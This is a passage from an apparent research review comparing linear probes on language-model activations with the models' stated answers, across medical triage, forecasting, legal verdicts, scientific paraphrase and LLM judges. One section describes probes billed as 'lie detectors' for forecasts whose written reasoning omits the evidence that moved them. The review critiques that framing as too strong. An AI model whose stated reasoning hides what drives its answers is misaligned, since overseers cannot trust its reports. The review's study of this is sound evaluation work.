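If the activations contain the right judgement, it might be possible to get the model to use it in its answers. The researchers tried four ways of doing this. For each, they counted the hazards the model had missed before but now caught (corrections) and those it had caught before but now missed (disruptions).

| Intervention | Misses corrected | Correct detections disrupted |
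|---|---|---|
| Concept steering, best setting | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
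| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The first attempt used Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that can each be turned up or down by setting an activation. The best setting turned the hazard-related concepts down to zero, although one would expect turning them up to help. Turning random concepts down corrected even more misses, so the edits seem to have changed answers indiscriminately. Steerling-8B was also a poor subject for the experiment because it had little skill at telling hazards from benign messages for the edits to restore. It flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the benign messages.

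The other three attempts used Qwen. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of many *features*, only some of which are active at once. The researchers trained one with 16,384 features on the activations from the 400 messages and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They then fixed the top 20 at their average level when the model caught a hazard, and also at twice that level. No detections changed. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But editing random features also changed nothing, so the edits may have been too small to affect any answer. An average of 1,455 features were active on each token, and the researchers fixed only 20.

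For activation patching, the researchers took the average activations for caught hazards at layer 22, subtracted the average for missed hazards, and added the resulting direction while the model ran. The fourth attempt, which they call a truthfulness separator vector, uses the same formula at layer 23. The two are nearly the same experiment at adjacent layers and gave similar results. Neither had a net benefit at strength 1. At strength 10, the separator vector corrected 19 misses and disrupted 4 correct detections, the best result in the study. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10, but at strength 5 the random direction did more harm than good while the separator vector gained 10 cases, so the separator vector probably carries some relevant information.

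Even the best result is hard to interpret, because corrections and disruptions cover only the 144 hazards and leave out the 256 benign messages. A model that became more likely to flag any message as dangerous would correct misses and disrupt few detections, so it would look like a success even though it would also send more people with harmless complaints to a doctor.

The parser's errors are a problem here too. The researchers argue that these errors don't bias the comparison, since they parsed the answers the same way before and after each intervention. But the parser's output also determined which hazards counted as caught or missed, and the direction comes from the difference between those two groups. If many answers were marked as misses because they were written in the third person, the direction partly represents phrasing, and some corrections may only have changed "contact the patient's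 provider" to "call your doctor". Reading the original answers more carefully recovered 40 hazards, while the best intervention had a net gain of 15.

### Knowledge, action and a fair comparison

The triage researchers conclude that finding information inside a model is different from using it to correct the model's errors, and that regulators should ask for evidence of correction. The study supports this well, since its probe reached an AUROC of 0.982 but this did not lead to a fix. The position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on the insides of models should be judged by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions. The triage researchers tested four methods by that standard and reported the failures.

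The researchers also suggest that the gap may be a fundamental property of language models that generate text one token at a time, but two small models and a few edits can't establish that. They themselves point to retraining the model, editing several layers at once, or leaving the model unchanged and using the probe as a separate alarm.

The failed corrections are also consistent with two explanations. One is that the model has judged the message dangerous, but the judgement doesn't affect the answer. The other is that the activations contain the words a probe needs to identify danger, but the model has never combined them into a judgement. The separator vector was only partly aligned with the probe's direction (a cosine similarity of 0.50, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions), so steering along the probe's direction would have been a more direct test, though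 not a decisive one.

Models can also fail to apply medical knowledge that they state correctly. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025), language models checked facts about clinical risk with an average accuracy of 0.86, but no model scored above 0.27 when it had to apply such facts to a case. One test item included the claim that injection-site pain posed the highest risk to patients in a trial. Heart attacks were rarer than the pain but far more serious, and models tended to judge risk by frequency alone. Both the knowledge and the failure appear in the models' output, so the problem lies in how they reason from what they know. Some of Qwen's missed hazards could have the same cause.

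For a fair comparison, researchers would ask the model for the probability that each message is hazardous and compare the AUROC of those probabilities with the probe's, separately for vignettes and real messages. They would also test a classifier trained only on the messages' words. For yes-or-no answers, they would compare the share of hazards caught at the same false-alarm rate, and clinicians would check the parser's reading of a sample of answers.

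### Stated probabilities can rank emergencies well

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, reused the vignettes from a published test of ChatGPT Health in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. In the original test, the consumer service recommended emergency care for only 48% of emergencies. The researchers asked several models, in separate queries, for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and for a recommendation.

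The models' stated probabilities had AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99. One of the models was GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health. It could rank the patients when asked for a probability, but ChatGPT Health missed half of the emergencies. Subtracting the service's sensitivity from an AUROC of 0.95 gives a gap of 47 points, which is close to the headline figure for Qwen but doesn't depend on a probe.

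Yamin and colleagues attribute much of this to the cut-off. If a missed emergency costs $c_m$ and a needless referral costs $c_r$, a patient with probability $p$ of an emergency should go to hospital when the expected cost of staying home is higher, that is, when $p\,c_m > (1-p)\,c_r$. Rearranged, this gives

$$p > \frac{c_r}{c_r + c_m}$$

A doctor who thinks a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral should refer anyone whose probability of having an emergency is above 1 in 11. A prompt that doesn't say how much worse a missed emergency is leaves the cut-off up to the model. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%.

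The cut-off explains only part of the shortfall. Needless referrals did not increase, whereas a lower cut-off alone would normally add some. ChatGPT Health also caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of false alarms. Its system prompt is not public, and the version originally tested is no longer available, so nobody outside OpenAI can determine what caused the rest of the shortfall.

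The AUROCs are also less certain than they look, because the main analysis has only four distinct emergencies. It counts 64, but each vignette appears in 16 versions that vary details such as the patient's race and sex. A broader analysis adds textbook cases and counts patients whom physicians thought urgent but borderline, which gives 640 emergencies among 1,248 cases. Its AUROCs were still high, at 0.88 to 0.94.

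The more recent models in the study (GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5) caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies in the main analysis without any instruction about costs, with false alarms on 12% to 28% of the other cases. A probe could therefore find almost no danger in these vignettes that the models' answers missed. This is a reason to be cautious about applying results from Qwen 2.5 7B to current systems.

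How a researcher obtains the probability also matters. *TRIAGE* (2026), a paper on predicting patients' risk from their medical records, cites results from six open-weight models on five medical datasets. The models' written probabilities discriminated worse than probabilities read from the score distribution, especially for smaller models. A small model's written probability may therefore leave out information that researchers could read from its output layer without training a probe.

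### Other probes for clinical risk

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) also probed models on triage vignettes from the same benchmark, in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*. They gave three small models 60 cases and asked each model to choose one of four levels, from "monitor at home" to "go to emergency". They mainly studied how the answer format changes the results, but they also trained probes to predict whether emergency care was an acceptable answer. On activations from the vignette, the probes had AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00. The models chose an acceptable level for 55% of cases (Gemma 3 4B), 75% (Qwen3-8B) and 82% (Gemma 3 12B).

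Half of the cases have two acceptable answers, and always answering "see a doctor in 24–48 hours" would be right on 38 of the 60, or 63%. Gemma 3 4B did worse than that. Across every possible ordering of the options, it recommended emergency care, the top level of the scale, in only 2 of 1,380 answers. A model that almost never uses the top level will miss emergencies however well it ranks patients, so the cut-offs between levels could again explain most of this gap.

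The probe's near-perfect scores are also open to doubt. There is no text baseline, and the 60 cases appear to come in pairs. The appendix numbers most of them E1 to E27 and F1 to F27, and each E case has the same correct answer as the F case with the same number. The other six cases pair up in the same way. If each pair is two versions of one scenario, training on 59 cases and testing on the remaining one leaves the other version of the test case in the training data. The probe could then succeed by recognising the scenario. Holding out both cases in a pair together would remove this problem.

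The same study shows that a probe's failure doesn't prove the model lacks the relevant information. On the last token before the answer, the probe for Qwen3-8B fell to chance (0.49 to 0.53), yet the model then chose an acceptable level for three quarters of the cases. Either the information was there in a form the probe couldn't detect, or later layers retrieved it from the vignette.

In all of these comparisons, the probe was trained on labelled cases and the model was not. Li, Li and Gao (2026) removed that advantage in *Beyond Final-Token Classification*, a study of suicide risk, by training both on labelled posts. They used 1,635 Reddit posts that annotators had graded on a four-level scale (indicator, ideation, behaviour and attempt). They fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer yes or no for each level, then compared its answers with the predictions of a probe on the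 activations behind those answers. The test posts came from users whose posts were not in the training data for either.

The answers scored 0.824 and the probe 0.837 on weighted F1, which combines the share of posts at each level that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that level. The 1.4-point difference is small but probably real, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 2.6. The gap was larger for the posts that matter most, those describing a suicide attempt, of which the probe found 74% and the answers 67%. On the related task of labelling 24 risk and protective factors, such as hopelessness or social support, replacing all of the answers with a probe made almost no difference.

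This result comes from one fine-tuned model on one dataset, and the fine-tuning will have changed the activations as well as the answers. But a gap of one or two points is much smaller than one of 53, which suggests that much of the difference in the other studies comes from training the probe but not the model on the labels.

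## Does the gap appear in law, science and forecasting?

Outside medicine, the best evidence on the internal-output gap comes from forecasting. The labels record what happened, so they don't depend on an expert's conventions. Forecasters also state probabilities, which researchers can score with the same measures they use for a probe's. Sarfati and colleagues compared probes with stated probabilities in three models, and the probes were better calibrated in all three. But in the one model trained specifically for forecasting, the stated probabilities discriminated as well as the probe did. Hardly any studies in law or science make this comparison. Most examine only models' outputs or only their activations.

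### A probe on a forecaster's reasoning

The main model is Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which the company Eternis made by training the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to forecast. Its prompt contains a question, some background and usually five news articles. One question was which court would hold the first hearing for a rapper facing a terror charge. The model reasons in writing, gives a short answer and states the probability that this answer is correct. About 37% of its answers are correct.

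The probe predicts whether the answer will prove correct. Since the prompt and reasoning run to thousands of tokens, the researchers had to pool the activations, which means combining them into one summary. Mean pooling takes the plain average over all tokens. Attention pooling takes a weighted average and learns the weights from the training data. The third method, covariance pooling, computes

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (L^\top \mathbf{x}_i)(R^\top \mathbf{x}_i)^\top$$

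where $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the activation vector at token $i$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. The learned matrices $L$ and $R$ each compress a vector of thousands of numbers to 64. Each entry of $C$ then records how strongly two of these compressed signals occur together across the text, which a plain average would lose. These entries are the probe's input.

The researchers tried all three methods at each of the model's 36 layers and at seven stopping points in the text. They chose a covariance probe at layer 21 that covers everything up to the end of the reasoning. They seem to have chosen it using the same test forecasts they scored it on, which would slightly inflate its score.

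### Better calibration, equal discrimination

Sarfati and colleagues tested the Eternis model on 3,020 forecasts, ten for each of 302 questions. They also tested two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, on 2,960 forecasts each.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
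| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The gap in the Eternis model is entirely a calibration error. Its stated probabilities are about right below 0.5 and too high above it. Answers it gave a probability of 0.93 were correct 70% of the time, and answers it gave 0.75 were correct 44% of the time.

Relabeling the stated probabilities would be a much simpler repair for this than a probe. Anyone with past forecasts and their outcomes could do it, changing 0.93 to 0.70 and 0.75 to 0.44, for example. The forecasts would stay in the same order, so the AUROC would not change. In a separate run of the same model, about 22% of the forecasts had a stated probability above 0.9, and about 72% of those were right. The calibration error in that run was about 0.12, and changing all of these probabilities to 0.72 would by itself cut it by roughly 0.04 or more.

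Sarfati and colleagues could have tested relabelling on forecasts, because they trained the probe on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes. They didn't, so their forecasting comparison sets a probability fitted to outcomes against one without that adjustment. They did test relabelling on competition maths, using a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. They relabelled the stated confidence with isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never reverses the order of the scores. The relabelled numbers had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe discriminated better than any alternative (0.929 against 0.865).

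Relabelling doesn't always work so well. For the original Qwen3-8B, which gave no stated confidence in this experiment, the researchers relabelled the token probabilities of its answers and got an error of 0.270, compared with 0.083 for the probe. In law, however, *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports success with an even simpler method. Combining a language model's predictions of case outcomes with a Bayesian calculation of the odds had ruined the predictions' calibration, and adjusting a single parameter restored it.

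Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The Eternis model's self-report ranked the forecasts as well as the probe did, and only its scale was wrong.

### Do the general-purpose models know more than they state?

The GLM models are better evidence of a real gap, because their stated probabilities also discriminated worse than the probe, and relabelling can't fix that. Part of the difference might come from what the probe had access to, because GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer during the reasoning and GLM-4.5-Air sometimes wrote a probability there. When the researchers removed such cases, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, with a 95% interval from 0.069 to 0.149. For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, with an interval that just includes zero.

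The GLM-4.5-Air result is the strongest evidence in this study that activations can be used to rank forecasts better than the model's stated probabilities do. But the probe learned from 11,835 forecasts with known outcomes, while the GLM models had no such training. The Eternis model, which was trained in forecasting, shows no gap in discrimination. This suggests that training can improve a model's stated ranking, though the models also differ in other ways.

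The probe may also be detecting which questions are easy. On the Eternis model, a probe limited to the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76, as high as the final probe's, before the model had written any reasoning or answer. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the answer and about 30% of the time when they didn't. A classifier given only the text of the question and articles might detect some of this difference. The researchers checked that probes trained on shuffled labels fail and that the length of the reasoning doesn't explain the GLM-4.5-Air result, but they don't report testing a text-only classifier.

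A trained probe may not be necessary. The researchers made the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B skip its reasoning, recorded how its probability was spread over candidate answers, and sorted the questions into thirds by this spread. When the model reasoned as usual, it was right on 56% of the questions with the least spread, 39% of the middle third and 13% of those with the most. Predicting correctness from the thirds alone gives an AUROC of about 0.71, calculated from these percentages. That isn't far below the probe's 0.76 on the smaller model, and it requires only the model's output probabilities. Reasoning also made little difference to the model's stated confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the confidence it stated with and without reasoning.

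### Unfamiliar sources and missing evidence

Sarfati and colleagues also tested the Eternis probe on questions from news sources outside its training data. Its calibration error was 0.064 on Sky Sports questions, against 0.089 for the stated probabilities, and 0.140 on Al Jazeera questions, against 0.178. The probe's error on Al Jazeera questions was three times its error on familiar questions. The stated probabilities also lost most of their discrimination on Al Jazeera questions (AUROC 0.587), so relabelling them would help little.

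Another experiment tested whether the model's written reasoning reflects the evidence behind its forecasts. For 354 questions, the researchers removed one news article at a time and compared the average of three forecasts made with the article to the average of three made without it. The stated probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated runs of the same prompt. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of these 107 cases. The researchers describe such probes as "lie detectors".

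That description is too strong. The stated probability did respond to the missing article, so the gap is between the forecast and the written reasoning, not between the forecast and what the model encodes. Some of the shifts may also be chance, since an average of three sampled probabilities can easily move by 0.05. If removing an article made no real difference, there was no need for the reasoning to change. When the researchers instead added a misleading article, the model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of 489 questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 12.

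All six authors work for either Eternis, which developed the forecaster, or Goodfire, an interpretability company whose research software ran the experiments with human feedback. Both companies benefit if probes look useful, so an independent replication with relabelling and a text baseline would be especially valuable.

### Court verdicts

*Peeking Inside LLMs* (Santra, Datta and Ghosh, 2026) is the closest legal test of stated against encoded judgments. The researchers gave three small open models documents from appeals to the Supreme Court of India and cases at the European Court of Human Rights, and asked for a one-word answer on whether the appeal succeeded or whether there was a human rights violation. They then trained a small neural network to predict whether each model's answer was right from its activations at the first token of that answer. When the network predicted an error,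 they reversed the model's answer.

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, using the best of four detectors in each case. The last row comes from the case counts in the paper.

| Source of the verdict | Indian appeals | European cases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, stated | 55 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with reversals | 75 | 75 |
| Mistral 7B, stated | 59 | 61 |
| Mistral 7B, with reversals | 73 | 73 |
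| Qwen2.5 7B, stated | 59 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with reversals | 76 | 73 |
| Always the more common outcome | 50 | 66 |

The apparent gap is 12 to 20 points, but the detector was trained on about 3,000 labelled Indian cases or 4,300 European ones, while the models were given no examples. With only two possible verdicts, predicting whether an answer is right amounts to predicting the verdict, so the detector is in effect an outcome classifier. In the European cases, answering "violation" every time would have beaten all three models' stated verdicts and come within 10 points of the best result with reversals.

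The study has no text baseline either, and the documents may reveal the outcome. The European documents include judicial reasoning as well as the facts and arguments. A court that has already reached its decision may describe the case in a way that favours that decision, and a classifier can learn to recognise such descriptions.

The detectors also did worse on the official test cases, where their accuracy was about 75% at best. On cases held back from the training collection, their AUROC reached 0.95, which usually goes with an accuracy in the high eighties. The mix of outcomes differs between the two sets, which may explain part of the drop.

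Santra and colleagues also had the system decline to answer when the detector predicted an error. This raised Llama's accuracy on the Indian appeals to 85%, but the system answered only 43% of the cases and withheld about a third of its correct answers.

Verdicts can be forecast usefully without reading a model's activations. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) forecast 102,721 US civil cases using only what was on the court record at each point before the decision. Their system combined the text of the filings with the results of similar earlier cases and the histories of judges and law firms. It picked the right outcome out of three (plaintiff win, plaintiff loss or settlement) 61% of the time. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95% to 97% of the time. Many of the remaining cases may be unpredictable from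 the record, in which case no probe could recover their outcomes either.

A single stated verdict is also a noisy measure. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on 500 questions from real disputes. The models sometimes named a different winner when asked the same question again, even with sampling randomness set to zero. A fair comparison with a probe would therefore average several stated verdicts.

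No published study appears to compare stated and encoded judgments of the strength of a legal claim or the standard of proof. Researchers would struggle even to label the cases. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) defines "preponderance of the evidence" as a probability above 50%, but it gives no figure for "clear and convincing evidence", which it defines as substantially higher confidence. US courts have resisted putting a number on the criminal standard. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes a 1983 Nevada case in which the trial judge told the jury that "beyond a reasonable doubt" was seven and a half on a scale of zero to ten. The state's Supreme Court reversed the decision because it considered reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative".

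### Legal factors

Lawyers often reason about a new dispute by comparing its facts with those of decided cases. A *legal factor* is a typical pattern of facts that favours one side. Suppose a company accuses a rival of stealing its trade secrets, but kept them on a shared drive that anyone in the company could open. The factor "no security measures" then applies and favours the rival. Experts have catalogued 26 such factors for trade-secret disputes.

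In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) trained probes on the activations of three small models to detect each legal factor in short passages. The AUROC was at least 0.998 for every factor in every model. But a classifier that used only words and pairs of words was also nearly perfect. Language models had written the passages to express particular factors, so the wording was probably a strong clue.

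These results can't show a gap between what the models encode and what they state, because Zhang and Ashley never asked the models to name the factors. The models might have named them just as accurately. Earlier studies found that language models can identify legal factors when prompted, but the three models here are base versions that weren't trained to follow instructions, so they would be awkward to test this way. Detecting a factor is also much easier than grading the strength of a claim, because a factor is either present or absent.

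Zhang and Ashley also searched sparse autoencoders for single features that would reveal each factor. The best feature for each factor had an AUROC between 0.86 and 1.00. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was best for two factors: that a rival *could* have discovered the secret by reverse engineering the product, and that a rival actually *did*. A lawyer needs to distinguish these, but a feature that responds to any mention of reverse engineering could score well on both without distinguishing them.

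Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, tested which neurons affect the legal answers of seven models. They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the right answer and switched off the top 0.5%. Accuracy on multiple-choice legal questions collapsed. For example, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a US legal benchmark fell from 67.8% to 0.2%, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 65.0%.

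So the answers depend on these neurons, but it's unclear whether the neurons hold legal knowledge. A model that had lost only its legal knowledge could still guess right much more than 0.2% of the time, so the damaged model had probably stopped giving usable answers. On another legal benchmark, switching off *random* neurons raised the same model's score from 14.2% to 43.6%, which also suggests that these scores depend heavily on how the model formats its answers.

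### Certainty in scientific writing

The clearest evidence in science concerns how models rewrite claims. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports, or to rewrite them for a newspaper or a patient. They checked whether the new text expressed the same certainty as the original. One report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for what the X-ray showed, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presented it as the explanation.

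GPT-5.4 mini compared each pair of texts without being told which was the original. Its judgements matched the human annotators' consensus better than a typical annotator's did (rank correlations of 0.47 and 0.34). The annotators agreed only weakly with one another, so individual judgements are uncertain.

By this measure, the models changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific findings they paraphrased, and 44% to 75% of those they rewrote as news. The rates for radiology sentences were lower, at 13% to 38%. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, typically 1.5 to 2 times as often. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences repeatedly, the share with inflated certainty rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five.

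However, some models lowered certainty more often than they raised it. Llama 3.3 70B did so with radiology sentences. The full-size GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46% of the findings it rewrote as news but raised it in only 15%, so it lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it. Instructions to preserve meaning and certainty, and to add nothing unsupported, reduced the average rate of certainty changes for news from 64% to 42% and made increases and decreases about equally common.

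All of this evidence is about behaviour. A model might drop a "may" because its activations no longer distinguish a tentative claim from a firm one, or because it has learned to write news stories in firm language. Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen the claims they agree with, by asking each model how far it agreed with each claim. The answers were almost unrelated to the changes in certainty (rank correlation about −0.1). But the test measured only stated beliefs, so it can't rule out a link with something the models encode but don't state. To look for one, researchers could train a probe to predict how certain the original claim was, and apply it while the model writes a version without the hedge.

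### Replication and peer review

Apart from the work on medical evidence grades, nobody seems to have published a probe study of scientific judgments or compared stated and encoded grades for replicability, peer-review scores or the certainty of claims. Existing studies mostly examine models' outputs. *Style over Substance?* (2026), for example, tests whether a model's review scores change when the same paper is reworded. *PaperScorer* (2026) covers both prompting and further training models to predict whether a machine-learning conference will accept a paper. Its prompts include the usual acceptance rate of around 30%, the kind of base rate that Tayebi Arasteh's zero-shot prompt left out.

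In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) used models to simulate the participants in 14 behavioural studies and checked whether the simulated answers supported the original findings. Human replications had confirmed nine of the 14. The best model, Mistral 7B, reached an F1 score of 77%. If that score treats a successful replication as the positive class, predicting that every study would replicate gives 78%. The result is therefore weak evidence that models can recognise unreliable findings, and it leaves open whether their activations contain more information than their answers.

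Repeated outputs can sometimes reveal a ranking that a single stated score doesn't show. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) illustrates this with four articles that human experts graded from one to four stars. A model scores each article five times, and its most common score is three stars for all of them. But its average scores are 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6, in the same order as the experts' grades, so averaging gives the correct ranking without a probe. Someone who saw only one score per article would probably conclude that the model couldn't tell the articles apart, and a probe that ranked them correctly would then seem to have found hidden knowledge.

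## When models grade other texts, do their scores lose information?

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. They use these "judges" to rank competing systems and select training data. In *pairwise* judging, the judge picks the better of two answers to a question. In *single-answer* scoring, it grades one answer on a rubric, for example by rating helpfulness from 1 to 5. Single-answer scoring is closer to how experts use a scale like GRADE, but the largest reported gap comes from pairwise judging.

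### Judges that prefer the better-looking answer

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied 64 open-weight evaluators, including a main panel of 50 judges. Their central test is the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs. In each adversarial pair, the worse answer looks better. Suppose, for example, that a user asks for a one-sentence summary and the judge must choose between one plain sentence and three polished paragraphs.

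Judges' verdicts can also depend on which answer comes first. To cancel this out, the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The judges' verdicts then matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance, while a probe on the same judges' activations matched them 84.6% of the time.

But always choosing the shorter answer gives 79.9% accuracy on this benchmark, so a probe could do well just by learning length. The researchers therefore removed the part of the activations predictable from nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. The probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4% and the verdicts 48.2%, so about half of the original 39-point gap remains.

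The wording of the answers might explain some of the rest, as it seemed to for Tayebi Arasteh's clinical claims, but Mukherjee and Sitaram report no baseline that counts words.

It is also unclear whether a length bias hides correct answers that the judges encode. If it does, removing the bias should improve their verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction in the activations that represents length and deleted it while the judges ran. This removed the length bias, but the judges agreed with the human labels no more often than before. The researchers claim only that a probe can recover the preference and that editing activations can change a verdict, not that the judges use the information the probe finds.

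### How much of the gain comes from length?

The researchers repeated the comparison on seven other sets of answer pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each method agreed with the human label. "Length alone" is a classifier that learns from labelled examples whether longer or shorter answers tend to win.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdicts, both orders | Probe | Probe's gain |
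|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68.4 | 90.7 | +22.3 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 45.6 | 84.6 | +39.0 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77 | 81.5 | 87.9 | +6.4 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 69.7 | 75.6 | +5.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 61.6 | 63.1 | +1.5 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 54.5 | 54.8 | +0.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 60.8 | 64.7 | +3.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 58.2 | 55.5 | −2.7 |

The probe's gain tends to be larger on benchmarks where length better predicts the label, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The researchers calculated this correlation for a smaller probe and for verdicts in a single order, but using the gains in the table gives the same figure. Most of the gain comes from two benchmarks, and the average gain on the other six is under 3 points.

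Mukherjee and Sitaram use the correlation to judge when a probe is worth using. They think judges are most likely to go wrong where surface features predict the label, so a probe of the activations should help most there. But a probe that had learned only length would produce the same correlation, since it would do best where length is most informative. The researchers reply that a length-only classifier is useless where length doesn't predict the label, as on JudgeBench. However, the probe is hardly better there, at 54.8%.

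### Comparisons with equal numbers of labels

Mukherjee and Sitaram also compared methods with the number of human labels fixed at 256. Across six judges and four benchmarks, a small probe was right 68.2% of the time. The judges' verdicts were right 56.8% of the time in a single order and 60.0% when averaged over both orders. A majority vote of five verdicts gave 58.1%, and telling the judge to ignore length and position gave 61.7%.

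This comparison is uneven because a majority vote and a fixed prompt can't learn from labels. A classifier that uses only length can, and it averages 72% on the same four benchmarks (LLMBar, RewardBench 2, JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena) in the table above. It may have been trained on more than 256 labels, but a rule about length needs few.

A second comparison used the 256 labels to fine-tune the judge itself with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. It covered four judges and three benchmarks.

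| Method | LLMBar | JudgeBench | PKU-SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original verdicts | 43.7% | 54.7% | 66.7% | 55.0% |
| Probe | 77.4% | 53.7% | 59.2% | 63.4% |
| Fine-tuned judge | 88.1% | 53.7% | 75.3% | 72.4% |

Here the fine-tuned judge's verdicts were 9 points better than the probe's. Much of the probe's usual advantage seems to come from the labels it is trained on, as with the suicide-risk posts studied by Li and colleagues.

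The third comparison had the opposite result. The researchers retrained all the weights of one judge, Mistral-Small-24B, on 3,349 labels and tested it on 590 new pairs. Its accuracy was 65.9%, lower than the original judge's (70.0%) and the probe's (75.3%). Accuracy fell from 71.6% to 56.9% on safety questions but rose slightly on the others, from 69.0% to 71.5%, still below the probe's 78.1%. The researchers used standard settings without tuning them, and one such run on one judge is weak evidence of how well fine-tuning can work. They don't claim that probes beat fine-tuning in general.

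### Predicting which verdicts depend on the order

Judging every pair of answers in both orders doubles the number of judgments. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested whether a probe could predict from the first judgment alone which verdicts would change when the two answers were swapped. The probe's labels record whether the judge changed its verdict, so they don't depend on human annotators' conventions.

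The researchers gave 534 JudgeBench pairs to four small judge models, three from the Qwen3 family and Llama-3.1-8B. Reversing the order of the two answers flipped between 31% and 50% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. When the researchers repeated 100 of the pairs in the same order, no verdict changed, so the flips weren't random variation. The first verdict was right for 60% to 69% of the pairs whose verdict held, but for only 47% to 51% of those whose verdict flipped.

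A probe on the activations just before the verdict predicted flips with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.85. The researchers compared it with a baseline that combined the judge's stated confidence, its scores for the two possible verdicts, the difference in length between the answers, and the judge's choice. The baseline reached 0.51 to 0.78, and the probe beat it by 0.06 to 0.11 for every judge. Without retraining, the probes also reached AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.85 on 1,802 pairs from MT-Bench. By contrast, a preference probe trained on LLMBar did badly when Mukherjee and Sitaram applied it to RewardBench 2.

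This is fairly good evidence that these judges' activations contain information about how stable a verdict is, beyond what their stated confidence conveys. The probe may still be detecting types of question on which verdicts often change, since the baseline doesn't include the words of the question or answers. The prompt also asked for a confidence score before the verdict, which may have made the score less informative. Shaik and colleagues did not measure how many second judgments a probe would save.

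### No gain on two rubric benchmarks

Mukherjee and Sitaram found no gap when judges scored one answer at a time. They used two benchmarks in Indian languages, Samiksha (medical advice) and Pariksha (questions about health, finance and everyday life). They tested 50 judges on Samiksha and 44 on Pariksha, with 80 human-graded answers from each. The table shows the average correlation with the human scores.

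| Source of the score | Samiksha (50 judges) | Pariksha (44 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated score | −0.006 | 0.013 |
| Best single layer | −0.005 | 0.003 |
| Probe | 0.017 | −0.053 |

This test is the closest in the study to expert grading, and reading the activations gave no benefit. The 39-point gap on LLMBar is therefore no reason to expect a similar gap on a medical or legal scale. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted the null result, because a judge that sees only one answer cannot compare answers by length or position.

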